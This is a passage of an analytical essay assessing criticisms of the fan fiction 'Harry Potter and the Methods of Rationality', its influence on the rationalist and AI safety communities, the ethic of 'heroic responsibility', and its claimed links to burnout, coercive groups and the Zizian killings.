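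su3su2u1 liked the subject and disliked the answer. Rowling never explains how the bank deals with such tricks, and he suggested better possibilities, such as coins made of a special gold that only goblins can find. Yudkowsky instead made the bank foolish so that Harry could beat it. The wizards' courts are no better, because politicians decide who is guilty, and Harry uses the ancient system of blood debts to his advantage at Hermione's trial. Ordinary schools have not suited him either. He has had private tutors since the best primary schools "didn't work out", partly because he lives on a 26-hour day.

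The chapter is titled "The Efficient Market Hypothesis", after the theory that easy profits are rare in real markets because somebody would already have taken them. Anyone who looks up the theory learns that Harry's trick should not work outside a fantasy novel. Unfortunately, the trick is much more memorable than the title, and a reader who takes it as a lesson about the world will expect experts to overlook obvious opportunities.

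The attitude is also older than the story. su3su2u1 recognised it from the Sequences, which he read as saying that everyone except a trained rationalist is insane. People who worked for companies set up to replace taxi firms and hotels also had reason to believe, without reading the story, that existing institutions could be beaten.

### Talking like Harry

Yudkowsky makes fun of the jargon in the scene where McGonagall lifts Harry's father into the air with a spell. Harry begins to say that "updating on an observation of infinitesimal probability" ought to feel more dramatic. His family and McGonagall give him a look, so he stops and says in plain English that he means finding out that everything he believes is false.

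Harry is ruder in chapter 5, where he sighs that he supposes there is no chance McGonagall would know what he meant by "fundamental attribution error". As su3su2u1 pointed out, this also condescends to any reader who doesn't know the term. In chapter 4, Harry says he is doing a "Fermi calculation" when he could have said he was estimating how much gold was in his vault.

Jargon can hinder the people who use it as well as annoy outsiders. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, which Fanlore quotes at length, one user worried that people on the site learned each idea under a single name and failed to recognise it when an outsider called it something else. They would then have trouble using the idea where it was needed.

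Most of the terms in HPMOR are not private to the community, however. Psychologists coined "planning fallacy" and "fundamental attribution error", and both appear in textbooks. The community's more peculiar expressions came from outside HPMOR. "Raising the sanity waterline" was the title of a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky. A former CFAR employee told The New Atlantis that people there used "pica", the medical name for a compulsion to eat dirt, for odd cravings that might point to something missing from a person's life. Readers probably learned to talk this way from one another.

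### The wish to abolish death

The criticism is strongest on the subject of death. A reader can accept everything Harry teaches about biases and still agree with Dumbledore that a wise person comes to terms with dying. One reader complained that most of the chapters about reasoning had nothing to do with death, and that the story presented death as bad without arguing for it. The plot also favors Harry's opinion by making it powerful enough to destroy a Dementor.

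Tara Isabella Burton made the best-known version of this criticism in a 2023 essay for The New Atlantis. She calls HPMOR perhaps the older rationalists' "most effective recruiting text", though she gives no figures. She thinks it attracted them with the hope of becoming more than human. She cites Harry's wish to discover the laws of magic "and become a god", and his vision of descendants among the stars who will "weep to hear that such a thing as Death had ever once existed".

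Burton had also attended a Secular Solstice, a rationalist winter ceremony, in New York in 2018. The organisers turned off battery-operated candles one at a time. When all but one were out, they asked everyone to think about the finality of death and the non-existence of God. The only hope they offered was to support science that might prolong life or end death altogether.

But Burton's own interviews suggest that people can come to this wish in many ways. Her main subject, whom she calls Vogel, grew up in evangelical Christian homeschooling circles, lost his faith as a teenager and ran a rationalist reading group before finding what he wanted in Nietzsche. He sees "the implicit desire to become a god" in Nietzsche, the occult and modern rationality. If he is right, HPMOR presented an old ambition in a new form.

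*More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science writer Adam Becker, examines similar ambitions among technology billionaires and the thinkers they admire, who expect superintelligent machines, space colonies and perhaps immortality. Becker argues that much of this vision rests on poor science, and that it offers an escape from death and from hard political questions. Harry's plan to use the Philosopher's Stone to restore people's health and youth would fit the pattern. Yet the story also treats his ambition as dangerous. According to prophecies, he may end the world, and he gets to pursue his plans only after the Unbreakable Vow binds him not to destroy it.

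The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that the bundle now drives the race to build a general AI, to the detriment of people whom existing systems already harm.

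HPMOR is awkward evidence for this argument. In chapter 23, Harry refutes a theory of pure blood, but he replaces it with one in which a single inherited gene decides who can do magic, so no amount of effort would make a Muggle into a wizard. On the other hand, he doesn't reserve long life for the talented. The bundle also includes people with opposite aims, since Yudkowsky wants to stop the large training runs that others in it pay for. Gebru and Torres could answer that both camps give an imagined machine priority over living people. That is a serious objection to how the field spends its money, but it doesn't depend on the fiction.

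Some readers clearly had feelings about death before they read the fiction. One, whose grandfather had just died, thanked Yudkowsky on LessWrong for the passage about weeping descendants, saying it captured "a lot of the outrage and hope for the future I have". Others disagreed with the passage. One thought that fearing and hating something nobody can yet avoid only makes life worse. Another thought that after a few centuries of grief, people might be quite willing to die.

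### Hermione

The complaint about women centres on a long storyline in which Hermione founds S.P.H.E.W., a society to produce more heroines. She and her friends fight the school's bullies and do well at first, but then they get into more trouble than they can handle, and Harry and Quirrell have to save them. Afterwards, Harry and Dumbledore discuss at length whether they should have let the girls fight. su3su2u1 said this felt like taking the girls' independence away after the fact, because it turned out they had been fighting with the real heroes' permission.

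The ending also displeased su3su2u1. Voldemort makes Hermione practically indestructible by giving her the powers of a troll and a unicorn when he revives her. In su3su2u1's view, she then becomes more or less Harry's lab assistant, whom he sends on quests. The first chapter also divides the sexes in an old-fashioned way, though the narrator is making fun of both parents. The father reads higher maths to show how clever he is, and the mother cooks his favourite meal to show how loving she is.

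In his interview with Gretta, Yudkowsky replied that the role of young hero passes from Harry to Hermione. The story partly supports this, since she is the one who is to destroy the Dementors at Azkaban, the wizards' prison. But it ends before she does so, after 660,000 words with Harry as the hero.

su3su2u1 did not think Yudkowsky had slighted her on purpose, and believed that Quirrell was nearly the only character who made things happen at all. If so, Harry is often a passenger as well. Hermione still suffers more from it, because her big storyline is supposed to be about women acting for themselves.

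### One author and one scene

By 2011, fans were comparing the story to Ayn Rand and calling it bait for a cult. In 2012, a supporter of the Singularity Institute listed features that the institute and LessWrong seemed to share with cults: core members lived together in a house, newcomers had to adopt new concepts before they could understand the most important ideas, and the leader wanted to save the world and needed donations to do it. The list appeared in a thread with 247 comments, where one person replied that LessWrong, unlike most cults, "tells you to question everything, even itself".

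Rand's followers were also told to think for themselves, so the same instruction in HPMOR is weak evidence that its readers do. It is better evidence that many people who came to AI safety through the story now disagree with Yudkowsky about AI, and that some work for companies he would like to stop, which they would not do if they deferred to him.

Yudkowsky sometimes made the suspicion worse. In July 2010 a member of the Dark Lord Potter forum sent him a private message about weaknesses in the story, especially its characters, and invited him to the section where members help one another improve. Yudkowsky declined and called the forum a cesspit. The first member posted the exchange publicly, and another recalled the first member boasting that he hoped to lure Yudkowsky there for the others to attack. Yudkowsky arrived about six hours after the exchange was posted and complained, reasonably,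 that he had written in private. Neither side looks good, and quarrels like this are common in fandoms.

At least once, he seems to have seen the danger of preaching. In what appears to be his comment on a LessWrong thread about the story, he explained that he had removed a mention of friendly AI because if people couldn't stop talking about it even when the subject was Harry Potter, "we may have a problem". He still kept using the author's notes to raise money for his institute.

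The notes also connect the story with a way of life. Its preface advertises job openings at a related charity, instructions for learning everything Harry knows, and a keyword that readers could use to find one another on the dating site OkCupid.

The rationalist habits that attract the most comment came from outside the fiction. Burton describes communal houses, some of them polyamorous, where rationalists tried to live by their principles. She also mentions a group, which the journalist Tom Chivers had written about, that split restaurant bills with a weighted game of chance. None of this appears in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose main characters are eleven-year-olds at boarding school. Californians were experimenting with communes and open relationships long before LessWrong, and high rents are reason enough for people to share houses.

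Burton also criticises the scene's willingness to tolerate fascists and other extremists in its comment sections for the sake of free debate. These commenters included Curtis Yarvin, a New Right writer who then used the name Mencius Moldbug. HPMOR contains something like this ethos, because Harry befriends Draco, an eleven-year-old raised to despise Muggles, and changes his mind with evidence that Draco collected himself. An adult with a following has much less reason to change his mind in a comment section.

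Recent coverage often links HPMOR to controversial people and groups from the start. *HPMoR and the Limits of Rationality* discusses chapter 1 and recommends, as further reading, a book of essays on the alt-right and two series from the podcast *Behind the Bastards*, one about Yarvin and one, from March 2025, about the Zizians, a group linked to several killings. Someone who first hears of HPMOR this way will come to it with very different expectations from a teenager in 2011 who was looking for more Harry Potter.

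### Influence or selection

Most of the culture predates HPMOR, so the story could have spread or changed it but can't have started it. Asterisk dates the rise of rationalist blogging to the mid to late 2000s, and Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences before he began HPMOR.

Some of the community's traits could not have come from a novel. Burton describes the people who commented on LessWrong and Slate Star Codex as mostly scientific or technical, with a higher share than usual identifying as autistic, though she gives no numbers. Reading HPMOR does not make anyone autistic, and few readers can have taken up mathematics because of it. If its readers had these traits more often than other people, the story must have attracted people who already had them.

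Selection can greatly change a group's make-up without changing anyone's views. In the invented example below, 100,000 people read the story, and a tenth of them already want to abolish death. These readers are ten times as likely as the others to join LessWrong.

| | Already want to abolish death | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance of joining | 2% | 0.2% |
| New users | 200 | 180 |

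Among readers, 10% hold the view, compared with 53% of new users. Someone who visited a meetup might well conclude that the book had converted the new users. The 380 new users amount to 3.8 per thousand readers, which is within the range estimated for HPMOR.

Influence is still likely to play some part. Experiments have found that stories shift beliefs a little on average, and a reader who spends dozens of hours with Harry has far more exposure than the participants in those experiments. The story could also change beliefs indirectly, through the community it leads readers to join. Someone who joins LessWrong because they enjoyed the plot may spend years among people who sign up to have their bodies frozen after death, and may come to find that normal.

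Nobody seems to have measured any of this. Respondents to the 2012 LessWrong survey reported how they had found the site and what they thought about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Their answers could be used to compare people who came through HPMOR with people who came through blogs. If the HPMOR group were no keener on cryonics than the blog group, it would be hard to argue that the story had much influence of its own. But if they were keener, the reason might be that the story appealed to people who were already afraid of dying.

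Researchers can tell whether the book changed readers' views only if they ask about those views before people open it. A trial of the Russian copies, in which some olympiad winners received theirs later than others, could include questions about death, experts and intelligence. It would have to cover winners who gave up on the book, because people who loved it are the most likely to have agreed with it from the start.

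On present evidence, the hope of abolishing death is the trait most likely to have come partly from HPMOR. Yudkowsky argues for it openly, makes it the subject of the most powerful scene in the middle of the book, and expresses it in sentences that grieving people remember. The vocabulary and the group houses came much more from the website and from California.

### What it costs the field

Selection can do harm even if the story never changes anyone. Suppose five researchers check a safety plan, and each has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 400 times. Now suppose one flaw in ten is invisible to all of them because they learned to think about the problem the same way. All five will then miss a flaw about one time in ten, and a sixth researcher with the same background would hardly help.

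The most likely gaps are in subjects the community has tended to look down on. Burton says its members were suspicious of the humanities and of letting emotion influence judgement. That is a handicap when working to make machines respect human values, since philosophers, historians and novelists have long studied those values. Alignment also depends on how companies and governments behave under pressure, and someone who sees institutions as merely stupid will be bad at predicting what they do.

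Burton interviewed people who had felt something was missing, including Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said he used to screen possible friends for whether they would make good allies in work on existential risk. He accepted the lack of anything more as a sacrifice, and compared it to a vitamin deficiency. He changed his mind only after depression and a severe stomach illness. He also came to think that intuition was a powerful way of finding things out, and that many rationalists had ignored it because it sounded mystical. Burton doesn't say whether Alterman had read HPMOR, but his case shows how a narrow culture can affect its members, however they joined.

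The format puts other people off before they start. Freethought Blogs' *Review of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2015) is by someone who says they "otherwise despise fanfic" and read this one because it was so well known. A busy official or professor with the same prejudice has no such reason to read it. If a colleague tells her that the best introduction to a danger facing humanity is a 122-chapter Harry Potter story, she may reasonably question both the story and the danger.

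HPMOR was never the only route into AI safety, or even to LessWrong, and many people who came to effective altruism through careers advice or podcasts may never have heard of it. It probably had the strongest effect on the field's early members, who went on to choose the research questions and hire their successors.

Without HPMOR, LessWrong would have relied more heavily on the readers of a few blogs about bias and programming, who were not a broad cross-section of people either. In 2012, people who had come through HPMOR were slightly more likely to be women than the site's users as a whole. Fan fiction has a largely female readership, and a Harry Potter story could reach people who would not have opened an essay about Bayesian statistics.

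## Whether the story's ethic of responsibility did harm

HPMOR gives moral advice as well as lessons in reasoning. Harry tells Hermione that a hero is to blame for whatever goes wrong, which he calls heroic responsibility. Many readers found the idea inspiring. It may also have exhausted some people, made it easier for coercive groups to keep others from leaving or, at worst, helped a few justify violence.

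### What Harry asks of Hermione

In chapter 75, during the storyline about the school's bullies, Hermione says she would have done the responsible thing, told Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry replies that this is what someone "playing the role of a responsible girl" would do. He says that under heroic responsibility, whatever happens is always your fault, and telling McGonagall does not pass the blame to her. The school rules are not an excuse, nor is someone else being in charge, and "even trying your best isn't an excuse".

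Ordinary duty has limits, so a pupil who reports bullying has done what the school asks of her even if the teacher then forgets about it. Under Harry's rule, she must also find out whether the teacher acted and, if not, keep trying other things until the bullying stops. The rule is close to consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong.

Harry's rule addresses a real problem. When many people could act in an emergency, each tends to assume somebody else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Readers who accepted Yudkowsky's argument about AI while the story was appearing also learned from him that almost nobody was working on the danger, so they had nobody in authority to hand the problem to, as Harry's classmates had in Professor McGonagall. Samin's list of 1,500 olympiad winners is a small example of a job everyone left to someone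 else, since nobody has found the time to contact them.

Some readers doubted that Hermione needed a new ethic, since Harry could have explained why McGonagall was unlikely to deal with the bullies, and Hermione could have checked that against what McGonagall had done before. Heroic responsibility, by contrast, applies no matter how reliable the teacher is. Another reader pointed out that Harry is describing how he judges himself, so a person could live by the rule without despising colleagues who go home at five. Heroic responsibility also demands much better judgement than ordinary duty does, because anyone prepared to set the rules aside has to work out what to do instead.

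### What the rule costs Harry

Harry's own judgement has already failed him by this point. Quirrell, who is a murderer, has persuaded him that a prisoner in Azkaban is an innocent victim, when she is really one of Voldemort's most devoted followers. Harry has refused to leave the problem to the authorities and has helped her escape on Quirrell's instructions, without consulting any other adult.

When Hermione dies, Harry applies the rule to himself. When McGonagall tries to console him, he answers, "That's not how responsibility works, Professor." He sees no use in blaming people whose behaviour he can't change, which leaves only himself. In HPMOR's *Chapter 91*, he works out that he should have found someone with a time machine to send a message two hours into the past, so that Professor Flitwick would have reached Hermione before the troll did. An engineer investigating a crash reasons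 in much the same way and may prevent the next one. But Harry can always think of one more thing he might have tried, so the rule gives him no point at which to stop.

The Unbreakable Vow, with its clause about consulting a trusted friend, finally limits what Harry may do on his own judgement. The limit is a sensible check on a hero who has been wrong before, but Voldemort forces it on him, so Harry never chooses to accept one. People who followed the serial also read his speech to Hermione about three years before the Vow.

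### Burnout and guilt

The fullest account of these harms is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with various groups around the rationalist community, and spoke to others who remembered its early years. Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included exes and former clients. They probably spoke more openly than they would have to a stranger, but Brennan was not a detached observer.

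One of them, Mike Blume, had been depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He would wake up tired and tell himself that the future of the observable universe "depends on me getting out of bed" and learning to program. He remembers this greatly improving his mood and his ability to do things. He also thinks that "you burn out on it eventually".

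An invented example shows how the belief can wear a person down. Suppose someone's whole career would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average. Spread over 80,000 working hours, it comes to one life for every ten hours, so taking an evening off seems to lose about a third of a life. The same calculation also supports resting, because someone who works 60 hours a week and gives up after five years has put in about 15,000 hours, less than a fifth of what a steady worker manages in forty years.

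Other people suffer because they can't contribute at all. Brennan describes rationalists who expect AI to end humanity soon but lack the skills or the health to work on the problem. If they think depression or procrastination keeps them from preventing extinction, they will do anything to cure it. Such people are prone to scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of doing wrong, and Harry's rule takes away the excuse they most need, that they tried their best.

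The burnout and guilt are believable, but it is unclear how much the story contributed to them. Brennan quotes nobody who blames HPMOR for either. People who think everyone they know may soon die have enough reason to feel guilty about a wasted afternoon, even if they never read chapter 75. No survey seems to have compared burnout among AI safety researchers who read the story with burnout among those who didn't.

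### Coercive groups at the edge of the community

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Brennan traces the trouble to a promise the Sequences seem to make, that anyone who learns the art of thinking better can solve their own problems and join the small elite that shapes humanity's future. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, including illness, poverty and rejection by their families. When they arrive, they find ordinary people with ordinary advice, and some keep looking for an authority who will remake them and give them a part in saving the world.

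At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, some teams set out to map the whole human mind. Members tried to say what they "really" believed, and someone who said in a session that they didn't love their partner might break up with them over a passing irritation. "Debugging" sessions lasted six hours or more. Researchers started to use "demons" as a metaphor for ideas that passed from one mind to another, and many came to take the occult seriously. They also lived together, dated one another and kept their work secret from other teams, so few outsiders could tell them they were going wrong.

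Teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better. Brennan draws the same contrast across all the groups, writing that the healthy ones spent their time on things that could visibly fail, such as computer programs, while the harmful ones spent it on long, tense conversations about their own members. One such conversation was a ten-hour argument about what it meant that someone had eaten the last chip.

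Brennan puts very little of the blame on fiction. HPMOR is mentioned in only one sentence, about how early rationalist writing, including the Sequences, emphasised "the lone hero, standing defiantly against an uncaring world". Brennan adds that real work on saving the world involves a lot of paperwork, and that some people wanted heroic acts on the scale of the threat. The essay links a role-playing game, *Mage: The Ascension*, to a harmful group much more directly. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took some of its beliefs from the game, and its leader had power over the other members because he supposedly understood those beliefs best.

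### The Zizians

The gravest accusation concerns the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as their leader. Members had fallen out with the rationalist scene they once belonged to. *The Leader of the Zizian Cult Is a Failed Computer Scientist* (Tisdale, 2025) reports that police arrested four of them in 2019 after they blocked the exits of a CFAR alumni retreat in protest.

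*A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) counts six deaths connected with the group. Two of the dead, Emma Borhanian and Felix Bauckholt, were members or associates. The landlord Curtis Lind shot Borhanian during an attack on him, and a border agent shot Bauckholt. Head Topics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*, a news summary, lists most of the charges and pleas.

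| Date and place | Dead | Who faces charges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham: her murder and the attempted murder of Lind. Both plead not guilty |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter Michelle: murder, since June 2026. She denies it |
| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder: murder. He pleads not guilty |
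| 20 January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut: Maland's murder. She pleads not guilty |

No one appears to have been convicted of any of these killings by the end of September 2026. The prosecutor in the Zajko case told reporters that he had no "smoking gun" and did not know who else took part, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*.

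Youngblut could face the death penalty. Her lawyers have questioned whether the official accounts of the shooting are accurate, Keays reported in July 2026 (*‘Substantial concerns’*). On 28 September her case had its first hearing in more than a year. The judge complained that prosecutors and defence were exchanging evidence too slowly and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

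LaSota's reported charges concern trespassing, weapons, drugs and being an armed fugitive, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. None of them is for the killings. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name Zizian and denies that there was a cult.

Brennan doesn't name any story as a source of the group's ideas. Even proof that its members had read HPMOR would be weak evidence that it influenced them, because so many people around them had read it too. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 71% of respondents had read at least part of it. If five people from that population turned violent for reasons unrelated to the book, three or four of them would probably have read some of it, and there is an 18% chance that all five would have.

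### How many killings to expect

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". A murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than one that follows a drunken quarrel. The interviewee offered no figures, but a rough comparison is possible.

Between 66,000 and 350,000 people had probably finished HPMOR by 2017. Western Europe has roughly one homicide a year per 100,000 people, and the American rate is several times higher. At the European rate, three to 14 of those readers would have killed someone from 2022 to 2025 even if the story had no effect. Five people currently face murder charges. Even if all five were guilty and had read the book, that wouldn't suggest its readers are unusually violent. HPMOR's readers are probably more educated and less violent than average, so the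 expected number may be lower.

The result looks very different for the rationalist community. LessWrong's largest survey had 3,083 respondents. In a group of that size, about 0.12 killers would be expected over four years, and five is some 40 times as many. If the community had 10,000 members, five would still be about 12 times the expected number. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because a community chosen for its killings is bound to have a high rate. The five also moved in or around one small circle, so they can't count as separate cases. Still, the figures give much more reason to look for a cause in that circle than in a novel with a very large and mostly peaceful readership.

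### Doctrine, isolation and illness

Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves were the main cause. Brennan thinks Zizians turned violent because they followed an obscure version of decision theory in which the right response to a threat is always to escalate.

A policy of always fighting makes some sense, but it works only on people who know about it and can choose to back off. Suppose a bully gains 10 points if you give in and loses 50 if you fight. If he is certain you will fight, he leaves you alone, so you lose nothing by having the policy. A police officer who stops a car knows nothing about the driver's theory, so it can't deter him and can only start a fight. The rule for unfair offers in *Project Lawful* is milder, since it allows most deals to go through.

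Heroic responsibility could have removed a restraint, even though it does not tell anyone to escalate, because a person who thinks that rules and other people's authority are no excuse has fewer reasons to stop. But a sense of heroic importance was evidently not enough by itself to lead to killing. According to Brennan, the Leverage researchers also felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived, but they lacked the Zizians' theory about threats, and nobody has connected them with a killing.

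Isolation probably made the theory harder to question. Several people told Brennan that new members would vanish from the internet for months, and the next news of them would be that police wanted them for murder. Snyder doesn't fit this explanation well, because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he is guilty, written doctrine may have mattered more than group pressure. But the group has no former members to interview, and Brennan admits that any account of what happened inside it is speculative.

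Illness may have contributed too. Many people in the harmful groups had psychiatric problems, and some Zizians practised a technique meant to let half the brain sleep at a time, which probably made it harder for them to think clearly. In July 2026 a Maryland court was still considering whether LaSota was fit to stand trial, according to Ngo Comment's *Lawyers for ‘Zizians’ Trans Death Cult Leader Withdraw, Delaying Case Again*, whose title shows its hostility. But most people with mental illnesses never hurt anyone, and Blume arrived at Benton House in a bad state and left in a better one. The doctrine best explains the form the violence took, while isolation and illness may explain why so few people who knew the doctrine acted on it.

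### What the same idea did for others

Blume's life also provides the best evidence in favour of the ethic. At Benton House he learned to drive and got his first programming job. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan calls a common career for a rationalist. Someone from one of the healthier groups remembers writing LessWrong posts, starting a rationalist novel, helping a person to immigrate and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Believing that the world's future was partly up to them seems to have motivated these people to do useful work.

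Brennan also gives rationalists credit for warning about AI early and for being right about COVID-19 when many others were telling people masks didn't work. Both required them to act on their own conclusions without waiting for an authority. The IMO medallist who partly credits HPMOR with his career in AI safety is another possible success, though he didn't say that heroic responsibility was what influenced him. Most useful work of this kind also needs only the modest half of Harry's rule. For example, a researcher can follow it without breaking any rules by reporting a flaw in an AI system and asking until someone fixes it.

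For the other half, Brennan suggests talking about "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that hold even when someone has a really good argument for breaking them. The term comes from the Sequences, so readers who went on to those essays from HPMOR could have found the warning there. Brennan also wants the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating lives spent on other things as pointless.

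The clause in Harry's Vow about a trusted friend would also be a useful safeguard for readers, but the friend has to come from outside the group. When someone in Black Lotus objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several followers to talk to the objector. If three of them told him he was in the wrong, he sent a fourth who agreed with him.
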